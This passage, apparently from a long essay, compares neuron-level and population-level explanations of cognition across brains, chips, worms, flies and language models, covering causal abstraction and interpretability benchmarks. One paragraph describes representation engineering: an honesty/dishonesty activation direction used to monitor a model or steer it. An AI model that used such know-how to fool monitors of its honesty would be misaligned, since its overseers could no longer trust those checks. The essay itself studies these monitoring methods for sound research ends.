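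Barack and Krakauer's main example is a memory task. Monkeys saw two pictures, one after the other. After a delay, they had to either judge whether a new pair matched the old one or pick the two old pictures out of three. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex during this task. Many neurons had *mixed selectivity*, meaning they responded to combinations of conditions, such as a particular picture in one version of the task. The researchers also estimated the population's *dimensionality*, the number of independent ways in which its activity could vary. Dimensionality was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, and this difference vanished when the researchers left nonlinear mixed selectivity out of the analysis.

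Exclusive-or shows why dimensions matter. If two neurons copy the inputs x1 and x2, their four possible states are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A later neuron that takes a weighted sum therefore can't tell the two groups apart. A third neuron that is active only when both inputs are on, like h2 in the first exclusive-or network, adds a dimension. The four states become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 2·h2 gives the right answers, which are 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the third neuron stops responding, the states return to the square and the answer for (1, 1) becomes 2. Barack and Krakauer think that something similar happened when the monkeys made mistakes, and that the population of neurons had lost some of the dimensions it needed.

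They also think that a Sherringtonian can't give this explanation, because dimensionality is a property of a population and not of any neuron in it. The small example makes that doubtful, because there we can say exactly which neuron supplies the third dimension and which weight uses it. In the prefrontal cortex, so many neurons contribute to each dimension that nobody can give such a list, but this may be only a practical obstacle. High dimensionality also makes it possible for a later neuron to compute an answer, but doesn't show that any neuron does.

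### What carries a meaning

Barack and Krakauer make a more basic argument about meaning. In their demanding sense of the word, a "representation" is about something, can be right or wrong, can occur when the thing it stands for is absent, and can combine with other representations. The system must also produce and use it. Neurons that respond when an animal sees an aeroplane don't yet qualify, because we would want to know whether the same activity occurs when someone plans a trip or remembers a flight.

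They argue that wiring can't supply representations of this kind. If single neurons carry the meanings, a wave that means "hello" and an identical wave that means "help" need separate circuits, and the number of circuits grows very quickly. Whole thoughts are even harder to explain this way. It is hard to believe that one neuron stands for the thought that snow is white. But if one neuron stands for snow, another for white and a third for "is", then the brain represents the pieces of the thought but not the thought itself.

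The argument works against anyone who ties each meaning to one neuron, but few interpretability researchers do. Their features are often directions across many neurons. The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a hybrid, with population patterns as the nodes and point-to-point connections between them. A combination can also get its meaning from how its parts are organised. In Gao and Gao's account of Qwen3-4B, no single component stands for the rule that complaints go with "bar", but the keys, labels and reader heads together let the model apply it.

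Barack and Krakauer also point out that the Hopfieldian view covers more systems. Anything that works by neuron-to-neuron connections can be redescribed as movement through a space, but some systems that move through a space may have no useful neuron-to-neuron description. This is true, but a description can apply to many systems without explaining them. A sandpile also moves through a space of possible states, and describing it that way does not explain a landslide.

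### What produces a pattern and what reads it

The mechanists' best reply draws on Barack and Krakauer's own definition, which requires a system to produce and use its representations. To establish that a pattern is a representation, researchers must therefore find out what produces it and what uses it. Decoding the pattern isn't enough, for the same reason that the probe on h1 didn't explain exclusive-or. Researchers have to intervene on the system to find out what it uses, and they are then looking for a mechanism.

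Barack and Krakauer can answer that the account of production and use may stay at the level of populations. One region's activity can drive another's, and it may not matter which neuron connects to which. In support, they note that researchers find the same path through neural space whichever neurons they sample. But sampling different neurons doesn't test what happens when neurons are removed. When Gao and Gao removed most of a model's heads, the model did far worse with random sets of remaining heads than with the chosen set.

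Single neurons with clear functions are also hard to fit into the Hopfieldian view. One example is grid cells, which are active when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. Barack and Krakauer reply that the population is more fundamental here too. The best way for a network to track position involves a ring-shaped pattern of activity, and grid cells develop as a by-product once learning has produced the ring.

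The modular-addition network is a good case for comparing the two views because researchers understand it so well. A Hopfieldian could say that the network adds by turning a point around a circle, and that the 512 neurons merely implement the circle. This explanation is shorter than one in terms of neurons, and it is the right answer to someone who asks why 70 + 60 gives 17. But the evidence for it depends on the neurons, since Nanda and colleagues could rule out other ways of getting 17 only by examining the weights and replacing neurons with formulas.

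Barack and Krakauer acknowledge two gaps in their view. They accept that sense organs and the spinal cord work through specific wiring, so population activity in the cortex has to receive its inputs and deliver its outputs that way, and they say a theory of this interface is still needed. They also say nobody has worked out which operations the paths through neural space carry out. Both gaps concern how patterns are produced and read, which is where a mechanist would expect to find them. Barack and Krakauer have a good case that the wiring is often the wrong place to begin an explanation, but a weaker one that an explanation could be complete without it.

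### One capacity in many materials

An older argument for higher-level explanation is that memory or belief might have a different physical basis in different creatures, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*. If this is common, an explanation in terms of one creature's neurons would miss what all the creatures share, however those neurons encode information. In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a comparison with economists, who can state laws about money even though coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common. Daniel Weiskopf has since argued that psychologists' models can explain behaviour even if their parts don't correspond to identifiable parts of the brain.

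Multiple realisation shows that the material is dispensable, but it is a much weaker argument against components, because the same circuit can be built from many materials. An exclusive-or network, for example, has the components h1 and h2 whatever chip it runs on. Barack and Krakauer concede this when they say that a Sherringtonian description can leave out cell types and chemistry and keep only the nodes and their connections.

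Whether one explanation can cover different systems also depends on what they share. The two exclusive-or networks share a task but not an algorithm, so an explanation based only on what they have in common can't be used to predict what either does with new inputs. Had they shared an algorithm, a single explanation might have covered both. A mechanist can therefore agree with Fodor that the best explanation sometimes applies to many kinds of system, and still ask for evidence that each of them works as the explanation describes. Weiskopf's position is harder to reconcile with the component requirement, since he denies that such evidence is always necessary.

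### How abstract a mechanism can be

Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, distinguish three ways neuroscientists use the word. In the narrow sense, a mechanism consists of detailed physical causes at a small scale, such as the opening of an ion channel. In the broad sense, it is nearly any causal system, even if researchers know only that activity in area A causes outcome B. Some neuroscientists also use the word for things that aren't causes, such as mathematical properties of a network's layout.

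This looseness causes practical problems. Journals and funding agencies ask for "mechanistic" findings, so scientists who study large-scale patterns are tempted to claim that they have found mechanisms, while reviewers with the narrow sense in mind can dismiss the same work. Ross and Bassett recommend keeping the word for the narrow sense and using others, such as "pathway", "cascade" or "network", for other causal structures. They think that no scale has priority in explanation, and that an abstract, large-scale cause can explain something without being a mechanism.

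Ross and Bassett's warning applies to the demand for mechanisms. The claim that every explanation of cognition needs a mechanism is almost empty if any causal system counts as one, and very hard to believe if only ions and molecules do. People who switch between the two senses can defend the weak claim and then draw conclusions from the strong one. The component requirement is somewhere between them, because the parts must be identified and have causal roles but can be any size. A mechanist could accept Ross and Bassett's vocabulary and make the same demand without using the word "mechanism". They would still want to know how area A causes outcome B, and Ross and Bassett agree that this is more than knowing that it does.

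Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins take a middle position in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They keep Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model map onto the mechanism, but allow the mapping to go through an abstract description if the model meets two conditions.

One condition is that the model must run. When it receives new inputs of the kind the real system gets, it has to produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A diagram with a single unit for each visual area can't recognise anything in a photograph, so it leaves out too much. Requiring new inputs also excludes models that merely summarise existing data.

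The other condition is that the model has to resemble a brain in the way that one brain resembles another. In the higher visual areas, no neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another monkey. Researchers therefore try to predict a neuron in animal T from a weighted sum of neurons in animal S:

n_T(x) = a₁·n_S1(x) + a₂·n_S2(x) + …

Here x is an image, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are the same for every image. Cao and Yamins argue that if this is the right way to compare two monkeys, it is also the right way to compare a monkey with an artificial network. A network shouldn't have to predict a monkey's neurons any better than another monkey's neurons do.

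The exclusive-or networks show how this condition can separate mechanisms. The quantities s and d from earlier are weighted sums of h1 and h2, so a network with s and d as its neurons would count as similar to the original. The network that measures how far apart its inputs are would not, even though it gives the same four answers. The original has the same hidden activity, (1, 0), for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas this network has (0, 1) for one input and (1, 0) for the other. Weighted sums of identical activity are identical, so they cannot reproduce that difference.

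The two conditions partly solve Franklin-Hall's problem of choosing the right amount of detail. A model needs enough detail to run, and it can leave out whatever varies between healthy brains. But Cao and Yamins regard weighted sums as provisional and think they are somewhat too permissive. For instance, part of the visual system has many neurons that respond to faces, and taking weighted sums could change how common such neurons are. Similar responses to the same images also don't show that the parts have similar causal effects.

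### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what neuroscientists would still have to do if they could record and change any activity in a brain. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that neuroscientists with this access would still be far from understanding thought. Researchers who study artificial networks already have this kind of access, limited mainly by computing time, but they still have to work out which algorithm a network is running.

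Geiger and his co-authors approach this through *causal abstraction*, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The maps have to satisfy

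τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that. Both sides have to agree.

Their example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, "same" or "different", also holds within the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. A natural algorithm has two intermediate steps:

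B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

Here is a simplified version of their network, for inputs that are 0 or 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

y = |h1 + h2 − h3 − h4|

To translate, we let B1 be 1 when h1 = h2, B2 be 1 when h3 = h4, and C be 1 when y = 0.

Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair is the same and the second pair is different, so the algorithm has B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. In the network, h4 is 1, the other three hidden neurons are 0, and y is 1, which also translates to C = 0. If we intervene on the algorithm by setting B2 to 1, B1 and B2 match, so C becomes 1. The corresponding intervention on the network sets h3 and h4 to 0, the values they would have if the second pair were the same. Then y falls to 0, which translates to C = 1, as in the algorithm.

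The equation has to hold for interventions on B1, on B2 and on both together, and in this network it does. The translation leaves out the extra neurons the network needs to compute the absolute value in the last line, because nothing in the algorithm corresponds to them. Causal abstraction allows such omissions as long as they don't make any of the predictions wrong.

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after redescribing the system's variables. Redescription matters because trained networks rarely keep one variable in one group of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same-or-different task and couldn't find B1 and B2 in any set of its neurons, but they found both after rotating the axes of a layer, a redescription like the one from h1 and h2 to s and d.

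The test also clarifies when a network represents something. Geiger and colleagues require that an internal state carry information about a property, that the system use this information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. All three hold in the example. After the intervention on h3 and h4, the network represents the two members of the second pair as the same when they are different, so its answer is wrong. Researchers can therefore test for representations in Barack and Krakauer's demanding sense.

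Mechanists have little reason to object to causal abstraction, because it requires interventions on identified parts of the network and a translation between levels, which are two of the things they asked for. They can object to relying on it alone, because it is too easy to satisfy if people may redescribe the network however they like. Someone therefore has to say which redescriptions are legitimate.

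Geiger and colleagues themselves worry about new cases. Suppose a child passes the test with shapes and faces, and then sees arrows that point up or down. If the child uses the algorithm above, B2 should come to represent arrows that point the same way, and the child should answer correctly. If the child fails, B2 represented sameness only within a limited range of objects. The interventions on the original pictures could have had the same results in either case.

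There is some evidence that finding the right variables helps researchers predict a system's behavior. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, who found that locating causal variables inside language models helped them predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one example, the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version uses a different currency. Geiger and colleagues think that such predictions are reliable only if the variables are native to the way the system works, and that identifying those variables would require understanding how the system learns.

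### Directions and workspaces in language models

Some AI researchers have adopted the Hopfieldian view explicitly. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues cited Barack and Krakauer's distinction when they introduced *representation engineering*, which studies a model's representations directly instead of starting from neurons and circuits. They gave a language model contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the direction in its activations that best separated the two. In the simplest version, if the average activation is (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the direction is the difference, (2, 0). They could then use this direction to monitor the model, or add it to the activations to push the model towards honesty.

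This is useful even if nobody knows how the model computes the direction, but it is incomplete as an explanation. The direction might reflect the wording of the prompts, and the model may behave differently when pushed along it than it does normally. An account of honesty in the model would also have to identify what determines the activity along that direction and what responds to it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) makes a much more ambitious claim at this level, that language models have something that functions like the *global workspace* one theory attributes to brains. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people are unaware of most of what their brains do, such as adjusting posture or turning marks on a page into words. They can describe, control and reason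 with only a small part of it, such as a plan to go shopping. According to the theory, this part is the workspace, a privileged set of representations that is available for many purposes while the rest of the processing stays automatic.

To find it, they built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each output of a system changes in response to a small change in each of its internal values. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the lens as measuring an activation's causal effect on what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts. For instance, if a small push in some direction raises a word's score by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 per unit in three contexts, the average effect is 1.0. The researchers use these averages to identify the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes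 on to say them.

The researchers call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) locates it in a band of intermediate layers. MindBlog reports that the J-space has all five properties the researchers used to compare it with a workspace. This is a claim about how the model uses information, and it leaves open whether the model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

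Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are well placed to judge the comparison, since they developed the workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents their commentary and others as independent perspectives. Dehaene and Naccache had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. This probably improved the paper, but their commentary is not a replication, and they have an interest in whether their theory applies to machines. The Hugging Face post reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start toward replication.

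A mechanist would find the J-space more satisfying than a direction that only separates two sets of prompts, because the lens picks out representations by their effects on the output and so reveals something about how the model uses them. The lens doesn't identify which heads or MLPs write to the J-space or read from it. In the Dallas example, the lens could in principle show whether the model was ready to say "Texas", but we would still need a circuit to explain how Texas led to Austin.

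Averaging can also hide effects. In the first exclusive-or network, starting from x1 = 0.5, a small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount when x2 is 0 and lowers it by that amount when x2 is 1. The average effect is zero, although x1 matters in both cases. A signed average would miss any representation that works like this. If the workspace theory is right about language models, most of their processing also takes place outside the workspace, so even a perfect account of the J-space would leave that processing unexplained.

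### Explaining a network by how it was trained

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested in 2019 that people who want to understand a network should look at how it came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the network's architecture, objective and learning rule, and Lillicrap and Kording argued that it is much easier to understand than the weights. They conjectured that the brain's rules of development and learning may likewise be far simpler than the wiring they produce.

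This kind of explanation is useful for understanding why a network has some property. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout led to the backup heads, and Gao and Gao found that the signal for repeated labels depends on the training data, but neither cause could be identified by examining the finished circuit.

Cao and Yamins have since developed the idea in a companion paper on optimisation, arguing that knowing what a system has been optimised for helps explain why it is built as it is. Geiger and colleagues develop it by connecting learning with the search for algorithms. They point to evidence that both people and artificial networks tend to learn compact solutions, and that networks begin to generalise when an algorithm replaces memorised answers, as happened with modular addition. If this is generally true, a short algorithm that solves the whole task is a reasonable first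 guess about what a well-trained network does. The guess can be wrong, as it would be for Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which predicted orbits well without learning the law of gravitation.

Mechanists can reply that the recipe often doesn't determine the result. Suppose someone successfully trains a network with two hidden neurons on the four cases of exclusive-or. The objective explains why the network answers 0 when both inputs are on, since training penalised every other answer. But both of the earlier exclusive-or networks have two hidden neurons and meet this objective perfectly. Someone could tell which of them training had produced from the weights, but not from the recipe alone.

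Neural networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for modular addition and still give the same answers. Researchers found that the mechanisms differed by looking inside the networks.

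## Whether knowing the wiring explains the behaviour

Researchers have complete or nearly complete wiring diagrams for a few complex systems, including an old computer chip, a small worm and a fruit fly. For artificial neural networks, they also have the exact strength of every connection. If explaining behaviour requires describing a system's components, these systems are the best places to test how much the components and their connections explain by themselves.

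### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood. It ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. A transistor's output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule, so the wiring was enough to simulate the chip and run its original games.

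The "behaviours" were the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

Computer science students learn a good explanation of this chip. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on other parts, such as a unit that adds the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers) and saves the result. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates made of a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone to this explanation, a small example of the hierarchy that Coward describes.

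"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first examined a chip's wiring. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor around three of the registers, including one that stored bits and two that mostly inverted signals. These patterns were real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the patterns did not reveal how it processes information.

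The researchers then lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the actual total of 3,510.) Calling one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, which any game might use. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three that had to add two numbers while starting up, a broken adder would stop only Donkey Kong, and this result would not show that the part was an adder.

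The other methods analysed the chip's activity.

| Method | What it found | How this compares with the chip's design |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting how often each transistor switches on against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to particular brightnesses | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are nearly independent, but the group is strongly coordinated, as in brains | The transistors interact in simple ways that these statistics don't reveal |
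| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Each region has its own rhythms, much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Several influences between regions, some of them only in certain games | Some are correct, but the method also found a link between two independent decoders and missed an obvious influence on the registers |
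| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording judged the results inadequate because, even taken together, they did not give the explanation that students learn. More data would not have helped, since the researchers could already record every transistor at every moment. Many of the results resembled published findings about brains, so they did not look like failures, and a neuroscientist who obtained them from a brain would have no design to check them against.

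### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains. A small team designed the 6502 chip in a few years, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has no randomness and allows any experiment.

The more serious objection, from Petrucco, is that learned systems lack a computer's separate levels. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* he points out that the same methods have worked much better on brains. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, erased specific memories in animals, and decoded where an animal is about to go.

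This is a good reason not to infer from the chip that correlations are useless in learned systems. It is a weaker defence of the lesion study, because learned systems also reuse parts for different purposes. The problem with that study was partly the behaviour it tested. Starting a game takes a huge number of different operations, so the experiment resembles deleting an attention head from a language model and checking whether the model can still write. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-2 small by comparing sentences that differed only in their names. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest having the chip repeat a single mathematical operation while researchers damage its transistors.

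The experiment therefore counts against particular methods more than against explaining a system by its components. The correct explanation of the 6502 does include its transistors. But the researchers' analysis didn't produce that explanation, even though they had the complete wiring and could predict everything the chip would do by simulating it.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 or 385 neurons, depending on its sex, and researchers have used electron microscopes to map the connections between them in both sexes. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, from 2011, describes such a map as likely to be necessary for understanding the nervous system but perhaps not sufficient. The 2019 review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concluded that researchers could not predict from the worm's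 physical connections how its nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how far the worm's wiring falls short of predicting how its neurons affect one another. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 living worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of these (6%), a strict statistical test showed that one neuron reliably affected the other. For many of the remaining pairs, the results were inconclusive.

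The researchers then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall agreement was poor. The simulation scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average response for every pair. Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs showed no effect.

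Part of the problem is that a wiring diagram doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. One neuron in the worm, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases another. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the signs and strengths that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The wiring diagram then matched the measurements better, but still poorly.

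They suspected that neurons were also communicating outside the wiring, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells, so they repeated the measurements in mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, although still not well. Part of what the diagram leaves out is therefore this chemical signalling, which can act in less than a second.

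These worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, so the atlas may not describe a crawling worm. The simulation also depended on assumptions about timing, which may have caused some of its errors. But researchers are making progress on parts of the system with models that use more than the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in 2025, simulates a core group of neurons involved in crawling. Without any stimulus, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that another group had also found. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the relation between wiring and function in the worm as a whole as a central question.

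### One rhythm from many circuits

Even a wiring diagram that included every connection would not show how strong each one is. The best-known demonstration comes from a small circuit that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire in bursts, one type after another, in a repeating three-part rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced "virtually indistinguishable" activity.

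There is similar variety in newer simulations. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (May 2026) collected model circuits whose neurons fired in the same order with similar timing. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of the range the model allowed.

Real animals may not vary this much, since they may use only a small part of what is possible. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can settle how real ones are built. The simulations better support a weaker claim, that the parameter values cannot be inferred from either the wiring diagram or the normal rhythm.

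How much this matters depends on what we want to explain. An account that fits all these versions explains why the cells take turns better than one that depends on a particular set of numbers. But the numbers matter if we want to know what a certain animal's circuit will do under stress. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing circuits that seem identical can reveal differences between them. For example, injecting current into a rhythmic network can shift its timing and reveal the strengths of individual connections. Similarly, an unusual input revealed a difference between the two exclusive-or networks.

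### The fly's compass

Neuroscientists can explain one circuit in the fruit fly much more convincingly. Some neurons in a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain track which way it is facing. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported that only one part of the ring was strongly active at a time, and that this "bump" of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in the dark.

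The wiring suggests how the bump moves. Other neurons receive signals from one position on the ring and send signals back to a neighbouring position. One set sends them clockwise and another anticlockwise, and when the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other. In a simplified ring of eight positions with the bump at position 3, the two sets push equally toward positions 2 and 4 while the fly is still, so the bump stays where it is. When the fly turns in one direction, the push toward 4 is stronger and the bump moves there. The same connections can then move it to 5.

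Researchers have also tested this explanation by interfering with the circuit. When they used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring, a new bump appeared there and the old one disappeared. This is what should happen if the positions compete by inhibiting one another. Wiring, recordings and interventions all support the same mechanism, and researchers know what the circuit is for. Even so, the wiring isn't enough on its own. Randi and colleagues cite this circuit as one in which connections change in ways that anatomy doesn't show.

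In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of a much larger part of the fly's nervous system, the adult brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They used simple model neurons and inferred from each neuron's neurotransmitter whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

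The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and set the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses by training the network to detect motion. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though they had not trained it on recordings of neural activity.

These results are much better than those for the worm, but the two aren't directly comparable. The fly models succeeded on particular pathways from the senses to a response, while Randi and colleagues tested nearly every neuron in the worm's head. Lappalainen and colleagues also used a description of what the circuit has to do, which the worm simulation lacked.

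### Artificial networks with known mechanisms

Artificial networks avoid the worm's problems, because every connection has a known sign and strength and no chemicals drift between the neurons. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers can also train a network to contain a mechanism of their choice, then check whether an interpretability method finds it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such small transformers and presents them as a minimum test, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to give correct results on the largest language models.

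For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model to choose between names using a known circuit. Each method scored every connection in the model by its apparent importance. The researchers then calculated, in effect, how often a connection inside the circuit scored higher than one outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and guessing should give about 0.5. The best method got 0.81, and random scores got 0.44.

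Exact patching of one connection at a time gave the most surprising result. It scored only 0.28, far worse than guessing, even though the other methods include approximations of it that need less compute. In GPT-2 small, however, its circuits came closer to the whole model's behaviour than those from any other method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the score was low because they ran this slow procedure on too few examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several are missing. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a clear example of the second problem.

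Later in 2025, three teams entered eight new methods in a public contest based on this benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that the best entries matched or improved on earlier scores for reproducing a model's behaviour. But the results include no scores for the new entries on the model with the known circuit, so they don't show whether the new methods are better at finding the right connections.

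A circuit can reproduce behaviour well without being the right one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) ran four methods on ten *InterpBench* models and on four tasks in ordinary language models. They extracted every circuit at exactly the size of the known one, information that researchers wouldn't normally have. They scored the circuits by their behaviour, not by how many of the correct connections they contained. On all ten *InterpBench* models, circuits from one method matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the built-in mechanism did.

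Geng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether faithfulness scores can be used to identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They gave a higher score to circuits whose output probabilities were closer to the full model's, then checked on new prompts which circuit in each pair gave the model's answers more often. For the ordinary language models, the higher-scoring circuit gave the model's answers less often in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

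Some of these reversals may be harmless. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives "Mary" 0.85 and another gives it 0.49. The second circuit is much closer to the model's probabilities but gives the wrong answer, and it isn't obviously the worse account. Other reversals are too large to excuse this way. When the researchers replaced the signals outside the circuit with zeros, some circuits scored better than one model's built-in mechanism even though they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

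Geng and colleagues blame the errors on replacing outside signals, which gives the remaining parts inputs they would not normally receive. They took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, this shows that the surrounding signals can change which circuit looks better, but not how many of the errors they cause. The check on new prompts also replaced outside signals, with ones from other prompts, so it did not show how the circuits work in the intact model.

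Finding the right features is harder still. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen. Three of them accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On data from real language models, partly untrained autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

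### What researchers have to add to the wiring

Someone can know every weight in a model without knowing which parts matter. This gap is smaller in weight-sparse transformers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that deleting the few parts of a circuit in these models severely harmed performance on the circuit's task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, which they can't do in ordinary models.

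Wiring limits the possible explanations of any network's behaviour, because a signal can't travel along a connection that doesn't exist. In the fly's compass, for example, the connections between neighbouring positions show which neurons could move the bump. Researchers need recordings of activity to find out which connections the system uses and when. Randi and colleagues' measurements of how signals spread predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on its anatomy did. But the chip shows that activity can also mislead, so researchers have to intervene during a behaviour narrow enough for the result to be interpretable.

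They also need some idea of what the system is computing. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. In language models, researchers can state such a hypothesis precisely and test it. Mueller and colleagues tested whether two models add by carrying the one. Suppose a model is working on 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and researchers replace its supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

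If the models add by carrying, they should contain a carry signal. In tests using one leading method for locating such signals, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer at most 65% of the time and Gemma-2 at most 35%, even at the best layer. The same method reached 84% and 88% when used to test whether the models answer multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the correct option. The low scores for addition could mean that the method was applied to the wrong place in the models, or that the models don't add by carrying. Reading the weights won't settle which is true until someone proposes another way the models might add and works out what results to expect from it.

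## Whether the evidence can single out one circuit

If two proposals about how a language model adds both pass every available test, researchers still don't know which one describes the model. This is the problem of *identifiability*, or whether the evidence, under stated criteria, picks out a single explanation. A different problem arises when two networks compute the same function in different ways, as the two exclusive-or networks do. Researchers can tell those networks apart by examining their weights. But when several explanations fit one network, examining the weights may not help, because all the explanations are about the same weights.

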